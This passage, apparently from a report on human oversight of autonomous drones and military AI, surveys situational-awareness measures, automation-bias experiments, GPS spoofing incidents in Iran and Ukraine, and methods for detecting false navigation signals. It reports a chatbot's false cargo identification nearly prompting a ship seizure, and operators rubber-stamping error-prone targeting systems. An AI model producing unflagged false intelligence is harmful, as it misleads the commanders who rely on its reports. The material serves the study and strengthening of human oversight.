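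The misled operator would get full marks on an ordinary test, but would get zero on a test scored only against the true position, the same as an operator who had been looking at a phone. The misled operator needs a second source of information, while the distracted one needs a break or someone to take over.

### Other ways to measure awareness

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s for air traffic control, leaves the displays on and the task running. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. The delay before accepting measures workload, and the time taken to answer correctly measures awareness. Durso reasoned that a skilled controller answers quickly by knowing where to look, without memorising everything.

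In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew, people rate the situation and themselves on ten seven-point scales. The scales form three groups: demands on attention (D), supply of attention (S) and understanding (U). The score is U − (D − S) and ranges from −14 to 46.

SART is easy to give after any mission, but people cannot rate their ignorance of things they have not noticed. An operator misled by a false position might find the mission easy and report U = 18, D = 5 and S = 22, for a score of 35. Another operator, who sees a river in the camera picture where the map shows a road, is confused and working hard. This operator reports U = 9, D = 16 and S = 24, for a score of only 17, despite being much closer to the truth.

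Experienced observers can also rate how well someone scans the displays, asks questions and shares information. They see behaviour that a questionnaire misses, but have to infer what the person believes. Alternatively, researchers can plant an event that an aware person would respond to differently from an unaware one. For example, they can have one drone turn towards a village and time how long the operator takes to stop it.

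| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness for weapons supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGAT | Reveals what the person believes at that moment | Requires a simulator that can stop |
| SPAM | Does not stop the task | The question itself directs attention to a drone |
| SART | Quick, and usable after a real mission | A confident but mistaken person scores well |
| Observer ratings | Cover teamwork and habits | Observers cannot see beliefs |
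| Planted events | Test whether the person acts in time | A failure does not reveal its cause |

Planted events and freezes work well together. If the operator fails to stop drone four, a freeze can show whether they did not see the turn, misunderstood it or expected the drone to turn back.

### The evidence for SAGAT and the objections

In 2021, Endsley published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 243 studies that used SAGAT or SPAM. SAGAT detected differences between the conditions being compared, such as two displays, in 94 per cent of the studies that used it, compared with 64 per cent for SPAM. The two methods predicted performance about equally well. Endsley concluded that SPAM had problems with intrusiveness and that its answer times partly reflected workload. Operators may also put off SPAM questions when they are busiest, so the method can miss the most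 important moments.

Endsley was evaluating a method she had invented, but a broader review also favours it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) covers 14 earlier reviews, which draw on more than 477 studies and describe 38 measurement tools. It found little evidence that most of these tools are valid. SAGAT had the most evidence of validity, and the review suggests using it as the current best practice despite concerns about its practicality.

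One objection is that a blank screen tests memory, when an operator may sensibly look up a drone's battery level as needed instead of memorizing it. Endsley replies that people in her tests could still answer accurately five or six minutes after a freeze, so they don't forget the answers during questioning. Her finding doesn't address facts the operator never tried to remember. SPAM is fairer for those because it keeps the display visible. But an operator may be able to detect an altered mission file only by remembering the commander's briefing, so that knowledge should be tested from memory.

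Freezing could also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In Endsley's air-combat tests, as many as three freezes in 15 minutes had no detectable effect on pilots' performance, but those pilots were busy. On a quiet watch, short interruptions markedly reduce the vigilance decrement, so a freeze at two o'clock would probably make the operator more alert at three. Researchers could avoid this by freezing each operator only once, some early in the night and others late, but they would need many more operators.

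The most serious dispute is over whether awareness scores predict performance. Endsley's meta-analysis tested whether any measure of awareness in a study predicted any measure of performance. Critics objected that this method favours a positive result. A study that compares four awareness scores with five performance scores makes 20 comparisons. If there is no true relationship and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 per cent significance threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

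The critics' meta-analysis found that the relationship between awareness scores and performance was weak on average and varied widely, with plausible correlations from −0.15 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.60 would account for 36 per cent of the variation in performance, while a negative one would mean people with better awareness scores did slightly worse. A newer analysis in the journal Ergonomics, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 265 results from 87 studies and found a moderate positive relationship.

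Endsley reasonably argues that not all awareness is relevant to every task. Knowing drone two's battery level will not help anyone stop drone four, and including such unrelated pairs of questions and tasks in an average will make awareness look less useful than it is. But if researchers choose the relevant pairs after seeing the results, they can mistake chance findings for real ones. They could resolve much of this disagreement by naming the pairs before the test. Until they do, a high SAGAT score is reasonable evidence that an operator knows the facts in the questions, but much weaker evidence that the operator will stop the drone.

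### Whether clearer displays help

Designers hope to improve awareness through transparency, which means having the machine display its reasons and plans as well as its status. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested this for the US Army with 45 college students who monitored a simulated robot vehicle accompanying an infantry squad. One group saw the vehicle's current status. Another also saw which parts of the terrain helped or hindered it, which explained its choices. The last group saw all of this plus the vehicle's projected status and its uncertainty.

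The researchers expected each addition to improve answers to questions about the vehicle, but the groups' answers did not differ significantly. Trust rose only in the group that saw the vehicle's reasons without its projections. Boyce and colleagues nevertheless concluded that transparent displays could improve both trust and awareness. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it provides little support for the claim about awareness. A display would be dangerous if it made people trust a weapon more without helping them understand it.

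Later evidence is more encouraging but still mixed. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, based on several reviews, that transparency tends to improve awareness and performance, though some displays also demand more mental effort. They add that explanations sometimes increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer seem more plausible.

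### Seeing the right answer and following the machine

People defer to software even when they have a clear and accurate display. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. The students knew the gauges were reliable, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

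Asking students for the gauge reading during a freeze at that moment could show whether they had stopped looking at the gauge or had seen the evidence and followed the computer anyway. More training in scanning the gauges would help only those who could not report the reading, because they had stopped looking.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, had earlier studied who is most likely to defer to AI. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a similar task, deciding whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, but gave some of them no advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to following its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

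If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to AI could make a commander more inclined to defer to it than no introduction would. The experiment did not test this, because it compared people with different backgrounds instead of training anyone. Its participants were also ordinary citizens who faced no consequences for shooting at the wrong aircraft.

### Extending the test to commanders and staffs

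To test a commander, researchers freeze the truck and the headquarters at the same time and question people separately. Endsley distinguishes team awareness, where each member knows what their own job requires, from shared awareness, where people have the same understanding of the facts they all need. The commander of the six drones needs to know that drone two's battery level will end the mission early, but does not need to know the level itself. UC San Diego's literature guide, *Situational Awareness*, notes that Endsley's meta-analysis also covered teams and argued for using SAGAT with them.

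Richard and colleagues define shared awareness as consistency across shifts, levels of command and partners, and list it separately from the accuracy of the commander's own understanding. The distinction matters when scoring a freeze because the operator and commander can agree on a wrong answer. If they answer the same 20 questions and agree on 18, their agreement is 90 per cent. But if only 12 of those shared answers are right, they have made the same mistake on the other six, and neither can correct the other.

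Sometimes one member of a staff has a fact that the others need. When the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two US jets in 2024, the strike group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to notice something badly wrong. Air Force Times reports that the lawyer saw friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled an anti-ship missile. Asking the whole staff "Which friendly aircraft are airborne?" during a rehearsal could show whether such facts reach the person who can order a ceasefire.

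A commander also needs questions that an operator may not:

| What the commander should know | Example of a question | How to score it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weapons' mode | Which drones could attack in the next minute if nobody gave another order? | Against the simulator's settings |
| The weapons' limits | Which of tonight's conditions make target recognition unreliable? | Against earlier test results |
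| The operator's state | How long has the operator been on watch, and which drone worries them most? | Against the watch log and the operator's own answer |

The mode question covers what the tactical director did not know or did not remember in 2003. The last question checks whether the commander is monitoring the operator as well as the six green tiles. Workload sensors could provide another comparison, but they would not show which drone the operator was worried about.

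### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to four people familiar with the episode, armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found it was false.

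An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to work out what the ship was carrying, drawing on its cargo manifest, other public information and classified intercepts. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to treating as reliable. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

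A commander who had read the report closely would have done very well on a conventional awareness test, even though their answers would have rested on a false statement about the cargo. They could have answered every question about where the ship was, what it carried and why it mattered from the report. They would have perceived the information, understood its significance and projected what might happen if the ship reached port.

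Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That probably describes the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it properly. It fits the commanders less well, because they may not have known that AI was involved, and people cannot defer to a machine if they think they are reading a colleague's work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to report how uncertain their sources are. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

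A useful test would therefore cover the evidence as well as the conclusion. In an exercise, researchers could add a false report to the intelligence the commander receives, freeze the exercise before the boarding and ask the commander four questions. What is the ship carrying? How likely is that to be right? Which parts of the report are observations, and which are inferences? Has anyone checked the cargo independently of the report?

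Researchers can score the second answer with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. A commander who is 95 per cent sure of a false claim scores 0.95², or about 0.90, while one who is 60 per cent sure scores 0.36. Both are wrong about the cargo, but the less certain commander has more reason to order another check before the aircraft take off.

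Outside an exercise, scoring is much harder. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so even months later the public record shows only that the report was wrong. It is also unclear whether officials discovered the mistake through a procedure that would work again or because one sceptical person happened to ask a question. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that no single set of guidelines governs how analysts use these tools. One source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and some officials described pressure on analysts to work faster.

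Old data can mislead commanders as badly as invented data. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating attributes the strike to probably outdated data in Maven, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control system. An officer could have known everything Maven displayed about the target without knowing it was a school.

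### AI systems that change after the test

The ship's analyst used a chatbot for separate tasks, but the Pentagon is now buying systems that carry out long chains of tasks on their own. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. Richard and colleagues examined whether existing tests could justify confidence in such systems. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

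The researchers found eight assumptions behind the established methods, and agentic AI weakens all of them. One is that a person can supervise the system, which requires situational awareness, a sense of where the system's competence ends, and the authority and time to intervene. The paper proposes ways to test the other assumptions but leaves this one for future research because it depends on experiments with people. The researchers call it the largest gap. Until someone fills it, they write, the promise of human oversight rests on "the presence of an operator rather than on evidence that oversight is exercised".

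SAGAT could provide some of that evidence, but their invented scenarios show its limits. In one, an AI system maintains a naval task group's picture of the sea from one watch to the next, carrying forward both sensor observations and its own inferences without marking which is which. An officer coming on watch could learn the whole picture and still be unable to tell a radar contact from a guess. The system's memory also changes its behaviour without any change to the software version, so nothing prompts a new test. A crew's good score might therefore not apply to the system they are using a few months later.

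In another scenario, an AI system reorders priorities during a campaign. It may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, but the new list looks the same either way. A commander who can recite the list has answered the perception question correctly, but asking why the order changed is more useful. Researchers can score that answer only if the system keeps a reliable record of why it made the change.

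Richard and colleagues worked from documents and did not test any fielded system, so they identify weaknesses in the evidence but do not show how often supervision fails. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have filled some of the gaps.

### What can be measured in live operations

Nobody can freeze six armed drones in flight or blank the operator's screen while the drones search for targets. The closest substitute is to ask a SPAM-style question during a quiet period. The commander might ask over the radio, "Which drone is nearest the road?" and compare the answer with a separate camera feed. The question will draw the operator's attention to the road, which spoils the measurement but may well improve the operator's monitoring.

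A shift change is a safer time to test memory. Once the relief operator has taken control, the outgoing operator can turn away from the screen and write down where each drone is, what mode it is in and any concerns. Comparing the notes with the display would reveal gaps in the operator's awareness, but not errors in the display.

Measuring body signals does not interrupt the task, but nobody knows how to infer awareness from them reliably. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed attempts to match these signals with direct measures such as SAGAT, because it was unclear which signals, if any, predicted awareness well.

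Commanders can also examine the operators' decisions. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when and why operators reject a system's recommendations, since approval rates rise both when the system improves and when people stop checking. The approval rate is more informative if testers know roughly how often the system is wrong. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system used to choose bombing targets in Gaza and wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

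Suppose a system with that error rate makes 1,000 recommendations and its operators approve 980. About 100 of the recommendations are wrong, but the operators reject only 20. Even if every rejection is correct, about 80 wrong recommendations get through. A commander can work this out without knowing which recommendations were wrong, though by then it may be too late to stop them.

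## Drones led off course by false navigation signals

In the freeze test, the misled operator marked drone four where its icon was, 2 kilometres from the drone itself. False navigation signals can cause the same error in flight. A GPS receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they arrive, and the civilian ones are unencrypted, so a receiver may accept an imitation.

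### The American drone in Iran

In December 2011, American operators lost control of an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA was flying near the Afghan-Iranian border. Iran soon showed the aircraft, apparently almost undamaged, on television. President Obama later acknowledged that it was American and asked for it back.

How Iran got the drone is much less certain. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's links to its operators and fed it false GPS positions, so it landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), a news item from a University of Texas research group, reports that the navigation engineer Todd Humphreys found this "incredible". The drone probably had access to encrypted military signals, which are very hard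 to imitate. Other engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors, which measure the drone's movements and need no outside signal. Neither the CIA nor the Pentagon offered an explanation.

The condition of the aircraft does not establish whether it was spoofed. One defence analyst argued that an engine or navigation failure would have done more damage, which left either electronic interference or a fault in the control system. But some US officials said the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display. *QUADFormer* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting attacks on drones, lists the capture as the most notable case of spoofing against a military drone, with more confidence than the public evidence justifies.

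The American operators knew they had lost control, but a simple fault could have looked the same to them. If the engineer's account is right, the drone received the false positions after the link had failed, so the control station could not have shown them and only a check on board the drone could have caught the deception.

### The test at White Sands

Humphreys and his students wanted to know whether anyone could mislead a drone in this way. In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they tried it on the university's drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was an unmodified $80,000 miniature helicopter of a type that police forces used.

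The drone was hovering about 50 feet up when the team's false signals made its navigation computer calculate that it was rising. The autopilot lowered the drone to compensate. A safety pilot took manual control just before it would have hit the ground, and saved it. Wang and colleagues write that it crashed, but the team's own accounts do not mention a crash.

A controller watching only the reported height would probably have seen the drone hovering or climbing while it was actually sinking. The safety pilot was on site and knew that the team was about to interfere. Someone supervising six drones from a truck at two in the morning would be neither on site nor forewarned.

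The drone also carried an altimeter, which does not use satellites. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) explains that the navigation software combined the altimeter's readings with the satellite data, and the false data still affected the result. A second sensor is therefore not enough if the software blends that sensor's readings with the false data instead of raising an alarm when they disagree.

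The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls the team's test the first unequivocal demonstration that spoofing can take over a drone. The test does not show that Iran did the same, because the Texas drone used civilian signals and the team controlled it only briefly. Shepard and colleagues themselves call Iran's claims "highly questionable".

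### Diverted drones in the war in Ukraine

Spoofing and jamming have since become routine. *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that Russia launched more than 54,000 long-range attack drones and decoys at Ukraine in 2025. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026) counts at least 57,549 more from January to October 2026. Most of these were variants of the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia calls the Geran, or cheap decoys that resemble it. The early Shaheds followed a preprogrammed route and exploded at the end of it, and nobody monitored them in flight.

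Military experts estimate that Ukrainian electronic warfare diverted about 40 per cent of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn 2026, according to ABC Color's *Ucrania recurre a la guerra radioelectrónica para repeler los ataques aéreos rusos* (2026). That estimate covers one heavily defended city and should not be applied to all 57,549 drones. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine uses electronic warfare against Russian ballistic missiles* gives a higher figure from Phantom Defense, which makes jamming equipment. The company says it detected more than 11,500 Russian drones in a year and neutralised about 7,500. But it benefits from reporting a high number, and a drone can be "neutralised" without leaving its course.

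ABC Color quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, as saying that Shaheds that lose their signals fly around Kyiv searching for one rather than falling. That gives air defences more time to shoot them down, but diverted drones still carry their warheads, so the people below remain in danger.

Ukraine's long-range drones have strayed into countries that are not fighting. In late March 2026, while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic, drones came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station at 3:43 a.m., according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Estonia's military commander was fairly sure the drone had carried explosives.

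Other drones crashed in Finland a few days later. In May, a drone came down near an oil storage site in Latvia. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) reports that the resulting row over national security led Latvia's prime minister to announce her resignation. On 19 May, a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia. The incidents were still happening in November, when at least four drones entered Baltic airspace in one night (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

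The most useful count published so far is Estonia's, reported in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). It lists 39 drones on 12 days, six of which came down on Estonian territory. Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week in March, according to Finnish military figures in Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*. All 39 would be 1.6 per cent of that week's drones. But the count leaves out drones that went astray over Russia, the sea or other countries, so it is a poor guide to how often diversion succeeds.

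The cause is also uncertain. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia deliberately redirects the drones into NATO countries. Military Times reports that the diversions could equally be a side effect of Russia's efforts to protect its ports. In December, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, still listed human error, technical faults and Russian air defence as possible causes. Ordinary error is plausible because some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Over that distance, an uncorrected heading error of three degrees would put a drone about 52 kilometres off course. The Estonian power station is less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, one of the ports under attack.

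### How the sender finds out

If a drone has no link to its operator, the people who launched it may learn that it was diverted only when nothing explodes at the target or another government reports a crash. Some drones crashed in the Baltic states before anyone detected them, according to 1News (2026). In August, Estonians found debris from a drone and could not establish when it had arrived. Herem says neither Russia nor Ukraine can follow drones along their whole routes, because radar detects objects below about 100 metres only intermittently.

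Interfax-Ukraine's *Around 50 parts in each Shahed manufactured in China and Taiwan* (2026) reports a Ukrainian weapons researcher's finding that some Geran drones now carry mobile-phone modems, radios and cameras, and can send back information about electronic warfare along the route. Moroziuk's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026) explains how drones relay video to one another and back to an operator, who can see where a drone is and correct its course.

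Associated Press' *Ukrainian midrange drones reshape the battlefield by targeting Russian supply lines* (2026) describes Ukrainian pilots who watch a drone's whole flight, which can last four hours, through its thermal camera over a satellite link. Their unit launched 800 drones in May and hit the intended target with 650, or 81 per cent. The link is not the only possible reason for that success, but it gives the pilots a chance to notice from the landscape that a drone is off course. Nobody can make that check when a drone flies a preprogrammed route without a link.

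### How a navigation computer can catch a false position

The drone's own computer can check its position many times a minute. It predicts where the drone should be from the last known position, speed and direction, and from inertial sensor measurements of how the drone has accelerated and turned since then. It then compares this prediction with the new satellite fix. Some gap is normal because both contain errors, so the computer has to determine whether the gap is too large to be chance.

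A common test divides the square of the gap by the square of the usual error:

D² = (e² + n²) / σ²

In this formula, e is the gap to the east and n is the gap to the north. The standard deviation σ is the typical size of the gap in each direction when everything is working, including errors in both the prediction and the fix. If these errors follow a bell curve, are equally large in both directions and are unrelated to each other, D² will exceed 9.21 by chance only 1 per cent of the time. Comparing D² with this threshold is a chi-squared test with two degrees of freedom.

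Suppose the satellite fix puts drone four 40 metres east and 10 metres north of the predicted position, and σ is 12 metres. Then D² = (1600 + 100) / 144 = 11.8. That is above the threshold of 9.21, so the computer raises an alarm. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 370 checks.

One false alarm in 370 checks is still too many for a computer that checks every second. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per check, each drone would produce about 36 an hour, and six drones would produce 216. If the designer reduces that chance to one in a million, the alarm threshold rises to 27.6 and the six drones together produce a false alarm about every 46 hours, but drone four's gap would no longer trigger an alarm. In setting the threshold, the designer faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a human watcher.

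The result also depends on how well the computer can predict the position. Small inertial errors build up, so after a long period without a trustworthy fix, σ might be 60 metres. The same gap then gives a D² of only 0.47, which is an ordinary value.

The test works best against sudden, large errors. ABC Color reports that during air alerts, phones in Kyiv often show their location as Lima, Peru. Any working consistency test would reject such a jump. Gradual deviations are harder to catch because each discrepancy can look like normal error. Some systems therefore add up small discrepancies over time and raise an alarm when the total grows too large. Wang and colleagues note that these methods still perform poorly when a drone manoeuvres sharply or its errors do not follow a bell curve.

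Their own system gives the gaps to a neural network, which learns to tell normal sequences from suspicious ones. In their simulations and flights with small four-rotor drones, it detected attacks better than many existing methods. It also switches off the suspect sensor, navigates with the others and switches the sensor back on when that seems safe. This keeps the drone flying, but the supervisor could miss the attack unless the display shows that the sensor has been switched off.

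An alarm shows only that two navigation sources disagree. A failing gyroscope can cause the same disagreement as a false satellite signal, so the computer needs more data to determine which source is wrong.

### Independent checks and their costs

*GPS Spoofing on UAV*, a 2023 survey of detection methods by Restivo, Dodson and colleagues, finds that checks using equipment already on the drone are the cheapest but usually the easiest to defeat. Stronger checks need more hardware, computing power or support from the ground.

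| Check | How it helps | Main costs and limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera against terrain | Compares the ground below with stored images | Needs recent images, a clear view and recognisable landmarks |
| Signal direction | Real signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while false ones may come from a single transmitter | Needs several antennas, which add weight and expense |
| Encrypted military signals | A forger without the secret key cannot easily imitate them | Needs special receivers and protected keys, and jamming can still block the signals |
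| Other vehicles or ground radar | Compares the drone's reported position with outside measurements | Needs radio links and radar coverage, and nearby drones may receive the same false signals |

Some attack drones already navigate by camera. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) describes Susanin, a system that compares the ground with images stored on board and that Ukrainian military intelligence documented on a recent Geran. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that this makes the drones less dependent on satellites. In UNN's *New technologies in Russian drones*, however, Beskrestnov calls Russia's new navigation systems imperfect. According to Fakti.bg, the head of the German drone maker Quantum Systems considers AI navigation not yet reliable enough over long distances.

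Antennas that can sense a signal's direction have improved quickly. Geran drones had four-element antennas in mid-2023, and Interfax-Ukraine reports that some now have 12 or 16 elements. In Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*, Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation predicts that antennas which filter out false signals could eventually make Russian jamming useless, but says they are still expensive. The expense matters more for a drone that flies once than for one that returns.

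Civilian drones cannot use the encrypted military signals. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues called for a digital signature in civilian GPS signals, so that receivers could check where the signals came from. Europe's Galileo satellites began offering a similar service in 2025. Shepard and colleagues also proposed a practical standard for larger civilian drones. Each navigation system would face four prepared spoofing scenarios in a laboratory and would pass only if, in every scenario, it either detected the spoofing or was unaffected by it. A military buyer could require something similar, though a system that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to other kinds of spoofing.

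Adding more checks helps only if they can fail separately. A false signal will probably give two GPS receivers on the same drone the same wrong position. A camera and a GPS receiver are much less likely to be wrong in the same way, so comparing them can reveal the error. An operator who checks the camera picture against the map is making the same comparison more slowly.

### Jamming, spoofing and malfunction on the screen

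An operator who sees a navigation warning needs to know its probable cause before choosing a response.

| What to check | Jamming | Spoofing | Malfunction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite fix | Lost or intermittent | Often looks healthy | Lost, frozen or erratic |
| The drone's icon | Freezes, or moves on an increasingly uncertain estimate | Stays on the planned line, or jumps | Freezes, drifts or jumps |
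| Other sensors | Agree with each other | Agree with each other but not with the satellite fix | One may disagree with the rest |
| Nearby drones | Often lose their fixes too | May have similar errors | Usually normal |
| After the drone leaves the area | The fix usually returns | The disagreement usually ends | The fault often remains |

Nearby drones provide some of the best evidence of interference. Suppose each drone has a one in 1,000 chance of a navigation failure in any hour. If failures are independent, two particular drones will both fail in the same hour only once in a million hours, on average. If both do, interference is a more likely explanation than two separate breakdowns. But if both received the same faulty software update, their failures are not independent and the calculation does not apply.

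False navigation signals can give a drone the wrong time as well as the wrong position. Faragher told The Telegraph that a date wrong by years or decades can crash a drone's software, which would look to an operator like a computer fault. Interference may also come from the operator's own side. Fakti.bg reports that Ukraine's Lima jamming system sometimes disturbs Ukrainian drones.

The drone's response also depends on its programming. The Kyiv Independent explains that some drones fly on when jammed, while others return to the last place they had a stable signal. An operator who does not know which response the mission file specifies could mistake a programmed retreat for a hijacking.

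### What the commander should ask for

The commander of the six drones cannot diagnose a receiver fault from six green tiles. A more useful display would show how certain each drone's position is, for instance by drawing a circle around its icon. If the standard deviation of the position error is 12 metres in each direction, a circle with a radius of 29 metres will contain the drone 95 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation grows to 60 metres, the radius becomes 147 metres.

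That calculation is valid only if the measurements are genuine. A spoofed receiver can report a small error circle in the wrong place, so the display should also show when a source that does not depend on satellites last confirmed the position. "Within 29 metres, confirmed by camera one minute ago" is much better evidence than "GPS healthy". The commander also needs to know if nothing has confirmed the position for ten minutes.

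The commander also needs a rule for aborting, agreed before launch. Under one possible rule, the drone could not attack if the circle extended outside the permitted area or the independent sources disagreed. If a target were 100 metres inside the boundary, the drone could attack with the 29-metre circle but not with the 147-metre one.

Stopping an attack is easier than bringing the drone back safely. Restivo and colleagues found that the most common safeguards are to hover until genuine signals return or to switch to another satellite system. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, and an enemy may be jamming the other system too. An order to return can send a misled drone somewhere worse, so the commander might instead choose a direction that leads away from people and that the drone can hold using its inertial sensors. Those sensors become less accurate the farther the drone flies.

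Under a strict abort rule, an enemy could stop attacks merely by interfering with navigation. A looser rule would let more missions continue but increase the risk of hitting the wrong place. The commander should choose how strict the rule is for each mission, since an error over open sea is less dangerous than one beside a town.

For a one-way drone with no link, the rule has to be in the mission file before launch, and the route matters even more. Estonia has advised Ukraine to choose attack corridors that keep its drones out of Estonian airspace, according to Forsal. A route farther from the border would leave more room for error but might be longer or pass more Russian air defences.

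## Two experiments on whether operators notice a compromised vehicle

If a drone's navigation computer fails to detect false signals, the operator may still notice them by comparing the drone's camera picture with its position on the map. A team at Duke University tested how well people can do this after a warning. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the Air Force Institute of Technology studied what officers do when someone attacks a vehicle's software and no warning appears.

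### Camera against map

In the Duke experiment, published in 2018, each of the 36 participants, aged 19 to 34, ran two 18-minute missions in a simulator, supervising three drones in one and six in the other. Their main job was to count road intersections in the camera image whenever a drone reached a target. They also had to keep the drones out of 21 hazard areas that appeared and disappeared at random.

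Over the two missions, each participant received 15 warnings that someone might be interfering with a drone's GPS. Eight were real, and in those cases the drone had already turned sharply away from its route. The map showed the drone where the false signals put it, while the camera showed the ground it was really flying over. The other seven warnings were false, and the camera and map agreed. To compare the two views, participants could look for a road junction, a stretch of coast or a distinctive building, and could steer the drone towards a landmark to get a clearer answer. If they decided the drone was under attack, they could override its navigation and send it home.

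Participants recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and dismissed 84 per cent of the false warnings (a d' of about 1.8). They judged at least 80 per cent of the warnings correctly in 65 per cent of the missions, and made no mistakes in 23 of the 72 missions. That is a good result for people who had had only a tutorial and one practice mission, but 12 participants permanently lost control of at least one drone.

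### Workload, speed and video games

Supervising six drones instead of three made no significant difference to how well people judged the warnings, but average damage from hazard areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4 on the simulator's scale. Participants may have dealt with the warnings first and neglected the routes. If so, a security warning about one drone could make an operator miss an ordinary problem with another, and a test that scored only responses to warnings would not detect this.

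People who took longer to decide were wrong more often. The correlation was −0.375, so decision time accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The Duke team took this as a sign that early detection is better, but it is just as likely that people took longer over difficult cases, such as a confusing stretch of forest, which telling operators to hurry would not make easier to recognise.

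The more often participants played video games, the more accurately they judged the warnings. The two who played daily made no mistakes, though two is a small sample. Seven of the 12 participants who lost a drone had no gaming experience, which is not very surprising because half of the whole group had little.

*Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Stutts's 2020 dissertation at Auburn University, gives the gaming result some support. At a simulated drone control station, gamers and trained aviators performed about equally well, and both did better than people who did not play games. Stutts suggests that this is relevant to the US Navy's rule that operators of its larger drones must first learn to fly crewed aircraft. All three groups took significantly longer to respond to cyber events. Unlike at Duke, task load affected how accurately people responded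 to those events, so the Duke result on workload may not hold at other control stations.

### What people looked at

The Duke team also recorded which features people used to match the camera picture with the map. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues) reports 641 attempts, more than one for each warning. Participants compared road patterns in 59 per cent of the attempts and were wrong in 15 per cent of those. They used changes in terrain, such as a coastline, in 24 per cent and buildings or other landmarks in 17 per cent, with error rates of 20 and 19 per cent. With these numbers, the lower error rate for roads could easily be chance. The simulated map also had plenty of roads, which are scarce in a desert and nonexistent at sea.

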